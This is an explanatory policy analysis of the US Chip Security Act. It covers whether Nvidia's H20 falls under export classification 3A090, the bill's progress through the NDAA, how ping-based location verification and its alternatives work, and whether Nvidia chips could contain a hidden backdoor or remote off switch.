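The Chip Security Act covers products by their classification numbers in the US export regulations, mainly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It sets no performance thresholds of its own, so whether it covers the H20 depends on whether the chip met the definition of 3A090.

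That definition uses total processing performance and performance density. The H20 performs about 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance of 2,368:

296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits, measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.91:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.91

A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any one of four tests. These are the thresholds that BIS introduced in October 2023 and that still applied when the CAC summoned Nvidia:

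| Total processing performance | Performance density | Does the H20 meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | No, 2,368 is less than half |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | No, 2.91 is too low |
| At least 2,400 but under 4,800 | At least 1.6 but under 5.92 | No, 2,368 is just too low |
| 1,600 or more | At least 3.2 but under 5.92 | No, 2.91 is too low |

The H20 fails the third test by 32 points, or a little over 1%. A chip of the same size that performed 300 trillion operations per second instead of 296 would have been covered. The H20 also comes fairly close to meeting the fourth test, which it would have met with a die of 740 square millimetres or less. The die area is approximate, but an error of a few per cent would not change the result. Nvidia obviously designed the chip with these limits in mind.

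The May 2025 bill would not have required location verification on the H20. Washington began requiring a licence to export the chip to China in April 2025, but that requirement did not change the thresholds in 3A090, so the H20 still lacked the classification number that would bring it under the bill.

The May version of the bill also covers products under classification numbers that are "substantially similar" to those it lists. The phrase describes the numbers rather than the chips, perhaps because BIS might reorganise its list.

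The June 2026 amendment is broader, covering products under the listed numbers or "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". A data-centre AI accelerator that misses the threshold by 1% could well count as substantially similar to one that meets it, but a chip maker could argue that the thresholds would be pointless if Commerce could ignore them. The amendment doesn't resolve this, so whether it would cover a new shipment of H20s would depend on how Commerce, and perhaps eventually a court, interpreted the phrase.

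The H200 is far above the 4,800 threshold, and by late 2026 Washington was allowing its sale to China case by case. If Nvidia resumed those sales under the new law, Commerce would have to require a security mechanism for them unless it granted a waiver. The CAC's complaint about the lawmakers' plans, which did not apply to the H20 in July 2025, would then apply to a chip that Chinese companies could legally buy.

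### The AI Action Plan and hidden trackers

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification, but it was a policy statement and did not oblige Nvidia to do anything. The recommendation showed that the idea had support in the administration as well as in Congress, at a time when the administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell the H20 again.

The bill's supporters have since emphasized its connection to the plan. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill "directly supports" the plan's recommendations and had benefited from technical help from the administration. Moolenaar said it would advance the plan by "implementing location verification". That somewhat overstates what the committee's text requires, since Commerce could rely on inspections alone and never query a chip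 for its location.

US authorities have reportedly hidden location trackers in some server shipments, but only in those they suspect. The Chip Security Act would apply to every covered export under public rules. A hidden tracker may show where a box went, but it becomes useless once someone unpacks the servers or finds the device, while an inspection or a ping can check on the chip later.

The bill would not require these hidden trackers or end their use, and the June amendment expressly preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. News of the trackers came out in August 2025, after the summons, so the CAC cannot have been referring to them when it complained about lawmakers. But they gave Chinese buyers a reason to doubt that openly declared mechanisms would be the only ones.

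### The chip industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disputes this and has said Nvidia privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

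The association's description, "untested", does not fit the whole bill. By then the drafts already accepted stock inspections and certified inventories, which companies have used for a very long time. The objection is more reasonable for pings, which nobody had used at this scale on chips belonging to customers who might be trying to cheat. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that the company already tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres. This makes "untested" sound too strong, but Google controls those buildings and has no reason to falsify the location of its own chips.

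The word "infeasible" also seems inconsistent with the bills' text. All the versions limit the main requirement to techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, and the June amendment requires Commerce to study feasibility and cost before it issues a rule. If pings turned out not to work, Commerce could not properly require them. The industry's more realistic worry may be that Commerce would overestimate what was feasible or choose a feasible but expensive method.

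Companies seem to have softened the bill somewhat. Huizenga said in March that it had benefited from "industry feedback", and the later versions include several terms that chip makers would want, such as longer deadlines, a choice of mechanisms and no compulsory hardware changes. The June amendment also excludes chips for home computers, ordinary central processors and network switches. Rehman assumes that the Semiconductor Industry Association got the deadlines extended, which is plausible, though there is no direct evidence for this in the post.

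Rehman's objection to the bill is the opposite of the industry's. Under the later versions, Commerce could take up to two years to study improved mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so exporters might not need them until four years after enactment, which is a long time for AI chips. Commerce could move faster, but an office with few staff is not very likely to finish early.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

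The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the bill new urgency. The bill had strong support from both parties, though sources differ on the vote. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a count of 42 to 0.

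Supporters of the Chip Security Act then tried to add it to the NDAA. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that gets into the final text is very likely to become law. By mid-July, the leaders of the Senate's defence bill planned to add three chip measures in a package of agreed changes, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The three were the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China; and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chip-making equipment.

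The administration had not publicly stated its position on any of the three at that point, and much of the technology industry opposed them. Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

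In November, spying allegations involving Nvidia gave the chip measures more momentum, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). US intelligence has made no official finding supporting the allegations, and Beijing rejects them.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls in the Senate, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill, and Scott's was the last approval they needed, Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Citing Bloomberg, Faisal wrote that negotiators could release the defence bill within days.

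As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act was not law. Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Negotiators can also drop a measure late, as they did in 2025 with the Gain AI Act, another chip export bill, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

The negotiators may have changed the wording again since June. Faisal describes the current bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that companies would still have alternatives to pings. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three measures, said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged". The June text is much milder, since it applies only to certain data-centre chips and would let Commerce accept checks by an inspector with a list of serial numbers.

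If the president signs the bill in late December 2026 and it keeps the June timetable, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027 and propose regulations by late September. The main requirement would follow by the end of 2027. Commerce would finish its first study of improved mechanisms by the end of 2028, and any rule based on that study could come as late as 2030. Nvidia and its foreign customers won't know whether to expect pings, inspections or paperwork until Commerce proposes its regulations.

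## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

The usual proposal is for a server at a known place to send the chip a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is fairly close to the server, while a slow reply proves almost nothing. This method, called ping-based location verification, can show that a chip is outside China but not which building it is in. The chip has to be switched on and connected to the internet, and it needs a secret key that nobody has copied. A ping does not let anyone turn the chip off.

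### Timing a reply

IAPS proposed the method for AI chips in 2024. It drew on research into a duller problem, which was how to check that a cloud company had not moved its customers' data to a cheaper country. One check works like this:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip uses its secret key to make a digital signature for that number, and sends the signature back.
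3. The server checks the signature against its record of the chip's identity and notes how long the exchange took.
4. Other landmark servers do the same, and the operator compares the results.

The number must be new each time, or someone could record an old reply and replay it from a computer near the server. The signature stops other computers from answering in the chip's place, as long as the key stays secret.

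The time sets a limit on the distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The message has to go there and back, so the server halves the time:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

This gives 100 km for each millisecond of the round trip. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds:

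200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Hainan, the Chinese province closest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be in mainland China. But the check does not confirm that the chip is still in Singapore, because it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, which are both less than 1,000 km away.

If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km from the server in Singapore, a range that includes Beijing, Delhi and Perth. The chip might be in China, or it might be near the server, with a congested network slowing the reply.

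Replies are always slower than the formula's ideal, partly because internet traffic seldom takes the direct route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. Such detours make chips look further away than they are, so they can make a chip that is where it should be look suspicious, but they cannot make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it is in Singapore.

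A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, because some private links are faster than ordinary fibre but none can be faster than light. A 10-millisecond reply would then mean the chip could be up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out Hainan. But the chip would have to reply within about 13 milliseconds to be cleared, compared with 19 at the fibre speed. IAPS tried this stricter limit on real ping times and thought that chips close to a server might fail it more than half the time.

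To confirm that an H20 sold to Shanghai was still there, the operator would want landmark servers nearby, and the Chinese government would have to let an American-approved organisation run them.

### What the chip needs and what it gives away

The chip needs a unique secret key, a way to sign messages with it, and software that can talk to the landmark servers. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have such a key and use it for remote attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and the state of its software to a distant party. Nvidia built attestation for confidential computing, a set of features that protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine.

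In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie said that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the silicon itself. Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute who used to write firmware at Intel, thought Nvidia could add pings through a firmware update without much work. According to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia agreed privately, but never in writing.

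The main information that leaves the data centre is a signature, which identifies the chip, and the timing of the reply. The server normally also sees the network address the reply came from. If it asks for a full attestation report, it also learns which firmware the chip is running. The ping does not carry the models or documents the chip is processing. Tao Burga of IFP told AI Frontiers that it would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip".

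A log of pings covering several years would reveal more than a single ping, including when each chip came online, when it stopped responding and roughly where it had been. IAPS suggests that regulators could look for large clusters of chips in one area, which might be training AI models. It adds that this would be impractical if the location were uncertain by more than several kilometres, as it usually is with pings. Network addresses and sales records could fill in some of the gaps, so a Chinese security official would have reason to care who kept the log.

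Whoever runs the landmark servers receives the replies. The chip maker could run them. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that Nvidia has since developed optional monitoring software that measures delays to its own servers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking. The third party would be more neutral between Nvidia and the US government, but it would hardly be neutral between the United States and China.

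IAPS says its proposal would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring" but would let owners make claims about their chips that others could verify. This is technically correct, because an owner can always block the messages. But if the law treats a missing reply as grounds for an investigation, the owner has little choice but to reply.

### How precise are pings in practice?

Alpay and Alpay (2026) ran the most detailed recent test, described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented Nvidia chips from cloud companies and checked whether the machines were where the companies said. They also calculated whether the timings ruled out each of 11 decoy cities around the world.

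| Test | Measuring points that produced usable timings | Smallest circle around a measuring point | Result for the claimed site | Decoy cities ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Consistent with the timings | 9 of 11 |
| V100, an older data-centre chip | 167 | 298 km | Chip placed within 270 km of it | 11 of 11 |
| B200, from the recent Blackwell generation | 168 | 79 km | Chip placed within 44 km of it | 11 of 11 |

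The results depended heavily on how close the measuring devices were. In the Sofia test, the nearest useful device was so far away that the timings could not rule out the machine being in Reykjavik. For the B200, a device replied in 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula puts the machine within 79 km of it. Alpay and Alpay also had to discard one device because its timing was physically impossible for its registered location. The method's accuracy therefore also depends on how well the operator knows where the measuring devices are.

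These numbers are encouraging for anyone who wants to know which country a chip is in, but nobody in the experiment tried to cheat, and the decoys were only points on a map. For the B200, the timed reply came from a network port on the host machine and did not carry the chip's signature, so strictly speaking the test located the machine rather than the chip. Alpay and Alpay say their method is meant for cooperative hosts.

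A separate demonstration did use the built-in identity of Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that it ran on ordinary Google cloud servers, which suggests that operators could rent landmark servers instead of building their own. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype successful but "rudimentary". The H20 is from the same generation as the H100, so the approach would probably work on it too.

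### Where pings fail

An operator cannot locate a chip by pinging it if the chip never replies. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips cannot respond during shipping or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. A smuggler's customer can also keep the chips off the internet. The system would then show that the chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

Pinging the chips would still have been useful in the Super Micro case, because those in the allegedly diverted servers would presumably never have replied from the address on the order. BIS might have noticed that a customer had received thousands of chips and switched on none of them. Unlike pings, the trackers that US authorities hide in suspect shipments work in transit.

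An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies. This does not help the owner much, because the area where the chip could be grows until it includes places where the chip is not allowed. AI Frontiers suggests that a range covering half the world would itself be a warning sign. That sign would be weak, though, because a bad connection can produce the same result.

Making a chip seem closer is harder, and also more serious, because it could clear a chip that is really in China. An attacker might try to do this in several ways:

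- A faster connection could use up any slack in the time limit. Regulators would probably allow some slack to avoid false alarms, so they would have to choose between bothering honest owners and giving dishonest ones some room.
- With a copy of the chip's key, another computer could reply in its place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features to resist advanced attackers who have the chip in their hands.
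- An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements directly.

IAPS divides potential cheats by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. A company that depends on its reputation would probably not cheat, but a shell company might. A government that did not mind being caught would be much harder to stop. Pings would probably deter the middlemen in Malaysia and Singapore better than they would a Chinese state laboratory.

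Tee and Happel propose to deal with stolen keys by identifying the chip from tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they update it varies from chip to chip. The server also sends a number, called a seed, that changes the race each time, so an old result can't be reused.

Tee and Happel tested the fingerprint on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. The sample is small, and they say they still need to check that the fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

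Timing is a bigger problem for this method. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a ping. A variation of only 1% in the running time would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km by the formula, which is further than from Singapore to Hainan. The fingerprint could already help confirm which chip was responding, but its running time would need to be much steadier to help show where the chip was.

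### Satellites, network addresses, records and inspectors

CSET's September 2026 study compared pings with the alternatives on four criteria, which were, roughly, verifiability (an outsider can confirm the result), accuracy (the result is precise enough to be useful), security (the result is hard to fake) and repeatability (the operator can repeat the check). Only pings and physical inspections met all four. Every other method fell short on security, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, discussed the results with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

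The main options compare as follows, with IAPS's accuracy figures for the three electronic methods:

| Method | What it shows | Accuracy | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | About 10 to 1,000 km | The chip must be online, and its key must be safe |
| Satellite positioning | Where the receiver is | About 3 to 100 m | Signals rarely get into data centres and are easy to fake |
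| Network addresses and nearby transmitters | Which network or transmitters the device is using | About 50 to 500 m with transmitters in a city; an internet address alone may be much vaguer | A relay elsewhere can hide the true source |
| Inventory records | Where the chip is supposed to be | As exact as the record | People can forge records or fail to update them |
| Physical inspection | Whether the chip is in front of the inspector | Exact | Costly, and out of date once the inspector leaves |

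Satellite positioning is far more precise than pings, but a chip's owner could fake the signal. IAPS cites researchers who deceived satellite receivers with about $200 of equipment. The chip would also need an antenna and a usable signal inside a building full of metal. Checking network addresses requires no new equipment, but an owner can easily hide a chip's location by routing traffic through another country.

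Inventory records are the weakest evidence of where a chip is, but all the other methods depend on them. BIS can't tell whether a ping from Singapore is a problem unless it knows where that chip is supposed to be. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them may lose track of the chips. CSET therefore recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing every chip's intended location and checking it, even after a resale. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

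Physical inspections give the strongest evidence when they are done well. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled inspectors by using dummy servers and by having one defendant pose as an assistant from a local law firm. They advise inspectors to check people's credentials in advance, look for altered labels and make sure that the machines run. Having a running chip sign a message with its key would be a stronger test, because a dummy would fail it, as would a cheaper chip with the wrong serial number stuck on it.

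Avellar and Grunewald also favour asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips, perhaps to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. They rate this as highly effective and argue that it would cause data centres little disruption. In one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s, operators already replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. CSET disagrees, finding that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. I find CSET more convincing because two days is long enough to fly a chip in from another country.

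Mail-in checks would also be about the worst choice politically for chips legally sold to China, because a Chinese company would have to hand its chips to American officials and then put them back into its servers. If the Chinese government is worried about tampering, it would surely prefer pings.

Video inspections avoid this problem, but CSET rejects them too. Avellar and Grunewald consider them moderately effective but worry that an owner could replace the live video with an AI-generated one. They suggest having the inspector give staff unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack.

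The chips in a data centre could also monitor each other. An interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that constantly check whether their neighbours are still there. This would reveal that a few servers had gone missing, but not where the group was, so a smuggler who moved the whole group might go unnoticed unless the owner also used another method.

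### What would it cost?

CSET calls the cost of a ping system "feasible but non-trivial". To compare pings with physical inspections, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections did not detect more than pings in any scenario. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but a single wrong assumption is unlikely to explain it because it held across so many scenarios.

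A ping system is practical because one server can check thousands of chips repeatedly, while an inspector has to travel. But a missing reply is only a lead, and investigators must still find out whether the chip was stolen or broken. CSET therefore recommends adding a small number of physical inspections to a ping system.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, at $25,000 each, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top figure is less than 0.3% of what Nvidia earned from the H20 in the quarter when Washington imposed its licence rule.

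IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $25,000 per server per year, that would pay for about ten servers for four years, with nothing left for the firmware. Ten servers might be enough to monitor a few smuggling routes, but not the whole world. None of these figures includes the cost of investigating leads, or the sales Nvidia might lose if foreign customers refused to buy chips that reported to an American-approved server.

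CSET suggests that BIS first let companies choose their own method, rather than make everyone use pings immediately, so that they can develop and test different systems. BIS could later require the ones that work best, or keep the choice open. That seems sensible given how little these methods have been tested against people trying to cheat. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks might deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

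### Why a location check cannot switch a chip off

The messages in a ping are a random number and a signature, neither of which is an instruction to stop working. If the timing suggests that a chip is in the wrong country, the operator can alert BIS, which can investigate the buyer or refuse future licences. The chip keeps running, as it would if the owner blocked the pings or every landmark server went offline.

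To disable the chip, Nvidia would have to add a separate function that makes it obey a stop command or refuse to work without permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes between an outside authority finding out where a chip is and geofencing, in which the chip works out its own location and restricts itself. AI Frontiers notes that making geofencing secure might require more extensive changes to the chip. This is plausible, since an owner would have much more reason to attack a system that could make an expensive processor useless.

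A kill switch can work without location data. Under the operating licences that CNAS proposed, a chip would stop when its key expired, wherever it was. Engineers could also combine a kill switch with location checks, as in the "region locking" that IAPS compares to printers that reject ink cartridges from another region.

American supporters of tracking sometimes overstate how firmly the bill would separate tracking from kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the June 2026 text contains no such ban.

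Both functions would probably reach existing chips through a firmware update. A data-centre operator in Shanghai could read the ping protocol and see that it contains no stop command, but would still have to trust that the update installed nothing else.

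## Could Nvidia's chips already contain a backdoor or a remote off switch?

Nvidia could probably have built a hidden off switch into the H20, but nobody has publicly shown that it did. The chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and outsiders cannot read most of it. To shut a chip down remotely, someone would also have to get a command to it. A Chinese owner can make that very difficult by keeping the chip off outside networks. This would not stop a hidden timer or a harmful update, however. Serious flaws in Nvidia's software became public in July 2025, but there is no sign that they were deliberate, and they were not in the chip itself.

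### Who controls what the chip runs?

Besides the cores that do the AI calculations, a chip like the H20 has several small processors that start it up, manage it and protect its keys. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an independent study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes these processors in detail for Nvidia's H100. The findings probably apply to the H20 too, since it is from the same generation. In release notes for its security software, Nvidia (2025) lists the H20 among the chips that support confidential computing, the set of features the researchers studied.

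The chip starts with a process called secure boot, in which each piece of software checks the next before letting it run:

1. A security processor starts from code that Nvidia built permanently into the chip. On some boards, a separate controller also checks this processor's firmware.
2. The driver, which is Nvidia's software on the server, passes the security processor the firmware for a second processor that manages the rest of the chip.
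3. The security processor checks Nvidia's digital signature on that firmware, and starts it only if the signature is valid.

Nvidia has authenticated firmware since its V100 chip, and later generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. In the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say these checks ensure that the chip always runs authentic, uncorrupted firmware.

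Secure boot protects the owner from a hacker who wants to replace the firmware, but not from Nvidia, which holds the signing key. A Chinese company that distrusts part of the firmware cannot remove that part or replace it with its own code.

The company may also install new firmware without thinking about it. Gu and colleagues found that the management processor's firmware usually comes bundled with the driver, so an owner who updates the driver, perhaps to get the newest CUDA features, also installs new firmware.

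The H20 has no internet connection of its own. The management processor communicates only with the driver, so a message from outside would normally have to go through the server. A message could also come through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators manage a server even when its main system is off. This controller can access some of the chip's settings and often has its own network port, so a careful owner would have to secure both it and the server's main system.

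Remote attestation does send information out, but only when someone runs it. The chip signs a report containing 64 records, many of them fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and checking software compares these with values Nvidia publishes. The software also queries an Nvidia server to check whether the chip's certificates are still valid. Each chip has its own certificate, so Nvidia could probably learn from these requests that a particular chip was in use and which network address each request came from.

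The closest thing to an off switch in Nvidia's public documents also involves attestation. When confidential computing is fully on, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" bit. If Nvidia revoked a chip's certificate, the standard attestation check would presumably fail. But users can set the bit by hand or leave confidential computing off, so Nvidia could not stop a chip this way if its owner wanted to keep it running.

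Telemetry is simpler. Software on the server can read the chip's temperature, power use and errors, but the data leaves the building only if some program sends it. The table shows what each function could do for an outsider:

| Function | Could it report to an outsider? | Could it make the chip refuse to run? | Could an outsider control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | No | Yes, if the firmware lacks a valid signature | Only Nvidia can sign firmware that the chip will accept |
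| Firmware | Yes, by passing data to the server | Yes, if Nvidia wrote it to do so | Through an update, or a command that the server passes on |
| Driver | Yes, if the server is online | Yes | Through an update, or over the server's network |
| Remote attestation | Yes, when someone runs it | Only in confidential computing, and the user can override it | Nvidia runs the servers that check certificates |
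| Telemetry | Yes, if software sends the data | No | No, reading the data gives no power over the chip |

Nvidia clearly has the access needed to add a hidden function, but none of these features is itself a secret off switch, and all have ordinary uses.

### What would a remote shutdown need?

A working remote shutdown needs code that acts on a command, a way for the command to reach the chip, and a secret that proves the command is genuine.

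Writing the code would be the easiest part for Nvidia. The company restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021, so it already knew how to make a product limit its own work. James Petrie, who thought Nvidia could add pings through a firmware update, proposed an openly declared off switch for AI chips the year before the summons. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), he argued that the switch would probably be simpler than the mining limits, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing. He estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six.

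An attacker could reach the chip through the server's internet connection, its management controller or a software update. An update is the most convenient route, since the owner installs it voluntarily.

Without a secret to protect the command, anyone who discovered it could switch off other people's chips. Nvidia already has a suitable secret, its signing key, and an update signed with it would need no further authorisation. For a separate stop command, Nvidia could put one half of a new key pair in the firmware and keep the other half to sign commands.

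Petrie warns that an attacker could steal a manufacturer's signing key or get an employee to introduce a backdoor. An intelligence agency could do either without Nvidia's management knowing, so even an honest denial from the company would not completely rule out a backdoor.

Petrie's own design works like the operating licences that CNAS proposed, so it needs no stop command. Each licence is a small signed file that allows one specific chip to run for a certain number of clock cycles, the basic steps by which a processor keeps time. When the chip has used them up, it looks for a new licence and does no calculations until it finds one.

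Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for this kind of processor, would use these up in about a week:

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 1,700,000,000 ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

A regulator could therefore disable a chip within days by not sending another licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a milder version in which a chip without a licence may slow down instead of stopping.

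Based on public documents, Petrie thought the H100 likely had the main hardware features his design required, though he could not tell whether it had enough secure memory to record used licences. The H20 probably has the same features, but it evidently doesn't openly require licences, because its owners would have noticed.

A hidden version is harder to rule out. Nvidia could have written the firmware to stop working after a long period unless a driver update quietly renewed it. But then chips whose owners never updated the driver would eventually stop working, and nobody has publicly reported that happening to H20s.

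### What does disconnecting the chip prevent?

An owner can run H20s on a network with no link to the internet, called an air gap. Outsiders then cannot send the chips a command over the internet, and the chips cannot send out telemetry, attestation reports or replies to pings. This works only if the management controllers are isolated too.

An air gap does not remove anything already in the chip. A hidden timer would keep counting, and a check at start-up could still fail. The 500-hour timer that Yuyuan Tantian gave as an example would have gone off long ago, but a longer one is possible. The first H20s reached China in 2024, so a timer that started when one of those chips was first used would have to be set for roughly two years or more to have not gone off yet.

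Updates can also cross an air gap if someone downloads the new driver on another computer and carries it in on a disk. The signature check accepts the driver because it really is from Nvidia. In principle, a command could also be hidden in ordinary data, such as a model file that the owner copies to the server. An air gap cannot defeat an operating licence either, because the chip stops working when no new licence arrives. Petrie suggests that owners of air-gapped chips could request their licences by email.

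The owner could refuse all updates, which would keep out any backdoor Nvidia added later but also leave known flaws unrepaired. Nvidia's chips also have rollback protection, which lets a chip record the oldest firmware it will accept and reject anything older. This is a sensible defence against hackers, but it may also prevent the owner from undoing an update.

Isolating the chips from the internet is also inconvenient. A company can train a model offline for long periods, but a public chatbot has to receive questions and send answers. The company running the chatbot can put the chips behind other servers that pass on only the necessary traffic, which would make a remote command much harder to deliver, though not impossible.

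### What did CNAS say existed in 2024?

Chinese state media relied heavily on *Secure, Governable Chips*, the CNAS report of January 2024. It is useful evidence of what American specialists thought chips could do at the time, and CNAS was fairly careful to separate existing features from those that companies still had to build:

| Function | What already existed | What companies still had to do |
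|---|---|---|
| Checking software | iPhones blocked unauthorised apps | Make chips insist on up-to-date firmware |
| Remote attestation | Google checked that chips in its data centres had not been compromised | Let users prove more, such as how much computing a training run had used |
| Operating licences | Some commercial hardware needed one | Add a security module to AI chips that would block them without a current licence |
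| Physical protection | Commercial features generally did not anticipate a well-funded attacker with the chip in hand | Make tampering leave marks, and later make it extremely difficult |

Yuyuan Tantian wrote that Nvidia's chips already had most of the functions needed for this kind of control, and that some were not yet active. The first claim is close to what CNAS wrote. The second suggests that the chips contain finished controls that only need to be turned on, whereas the CNAS report's summary describes components with other uses, which engineers would have to extend and strengthen.

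CNAS made one point that should still worry a Chinese buyer: once the government had made these features compulsory, officials could hold off on using them and still respond quickly to new threats, because the features would already be installed. The proposed security module would also force users to install updates that fixed flaws, so a Chinese owner could no longer protect itself by staying on old firmware.

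Nvidia had already designed the H20 when the report was published, so the report's hardware proposals could not have affected the chip's design. CNAS's fastest estimate for the work was 18 months, so even firms that started on the day of publication would have finished in July 2025, the month of the summons. Only a firmware update could have added an early version of an operating licence to the chip.

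Later American proposals also treated the off switch as a future feature. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposed adapting security features in chips such as the H100 so that a chip could detect that it had crossed a forbidden border and disable itself. In September, after the summons, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed putting thousands of small security blocks into upcoming chips, with each block checking for permission. It argued that a switch in the firmware might have a single weak point that a skilled attacker could find.

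These researchers evidently did not know of a working off switch in Nvidia's chips. They might not have known about a secret one, but their work does not support the CAC's suggestion that American experts had revealed a finished technology.

### The flaws disclosed in July 2025

The CAC said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It did not name any, but it may have meant several real vulnerabilities that became public that month.

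Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the most serious of these, a flaw the cloud security company found in the Nvidia Container Toolkit. A container holds a program and keeps it apart from other programs on the same machine. Cloud companies use containers to let several customers share a server, and the toolkit lets those containers use Nvidia's chips. Because of a configuration mistake, a malicious container could escape and take full control of the server. Wiz did this with three lines of code, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

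That could be disastrous for a cloud company, since the attacker might read other customers' data or shut down their work. The attacker first has to get a malicious container onto the server, so a company that uses its own H20s and runs only programs it trusts is much less exposed. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record of the flaw, includes an 18 July assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no exploitation.

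Nvidia also published fixes for its display driver in July. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists flaws with severity scores of 7.1, 7.3 and 7.8. One could let an attacker reach memory outside the permitted area, and others could let an attacker change data or stop a system from working.

All of these flaws were in software that runs on the server. They were not specific to the H20 and affected Nvidia customers in many countries, including the United States. Any intelligence agency, including a Chinese one, or a criminal could have used them before owners installed the fixes. Chinese companies had good reason to update their software, but the flaws were very weak evidence that Nvidia had sabotaged the H20.

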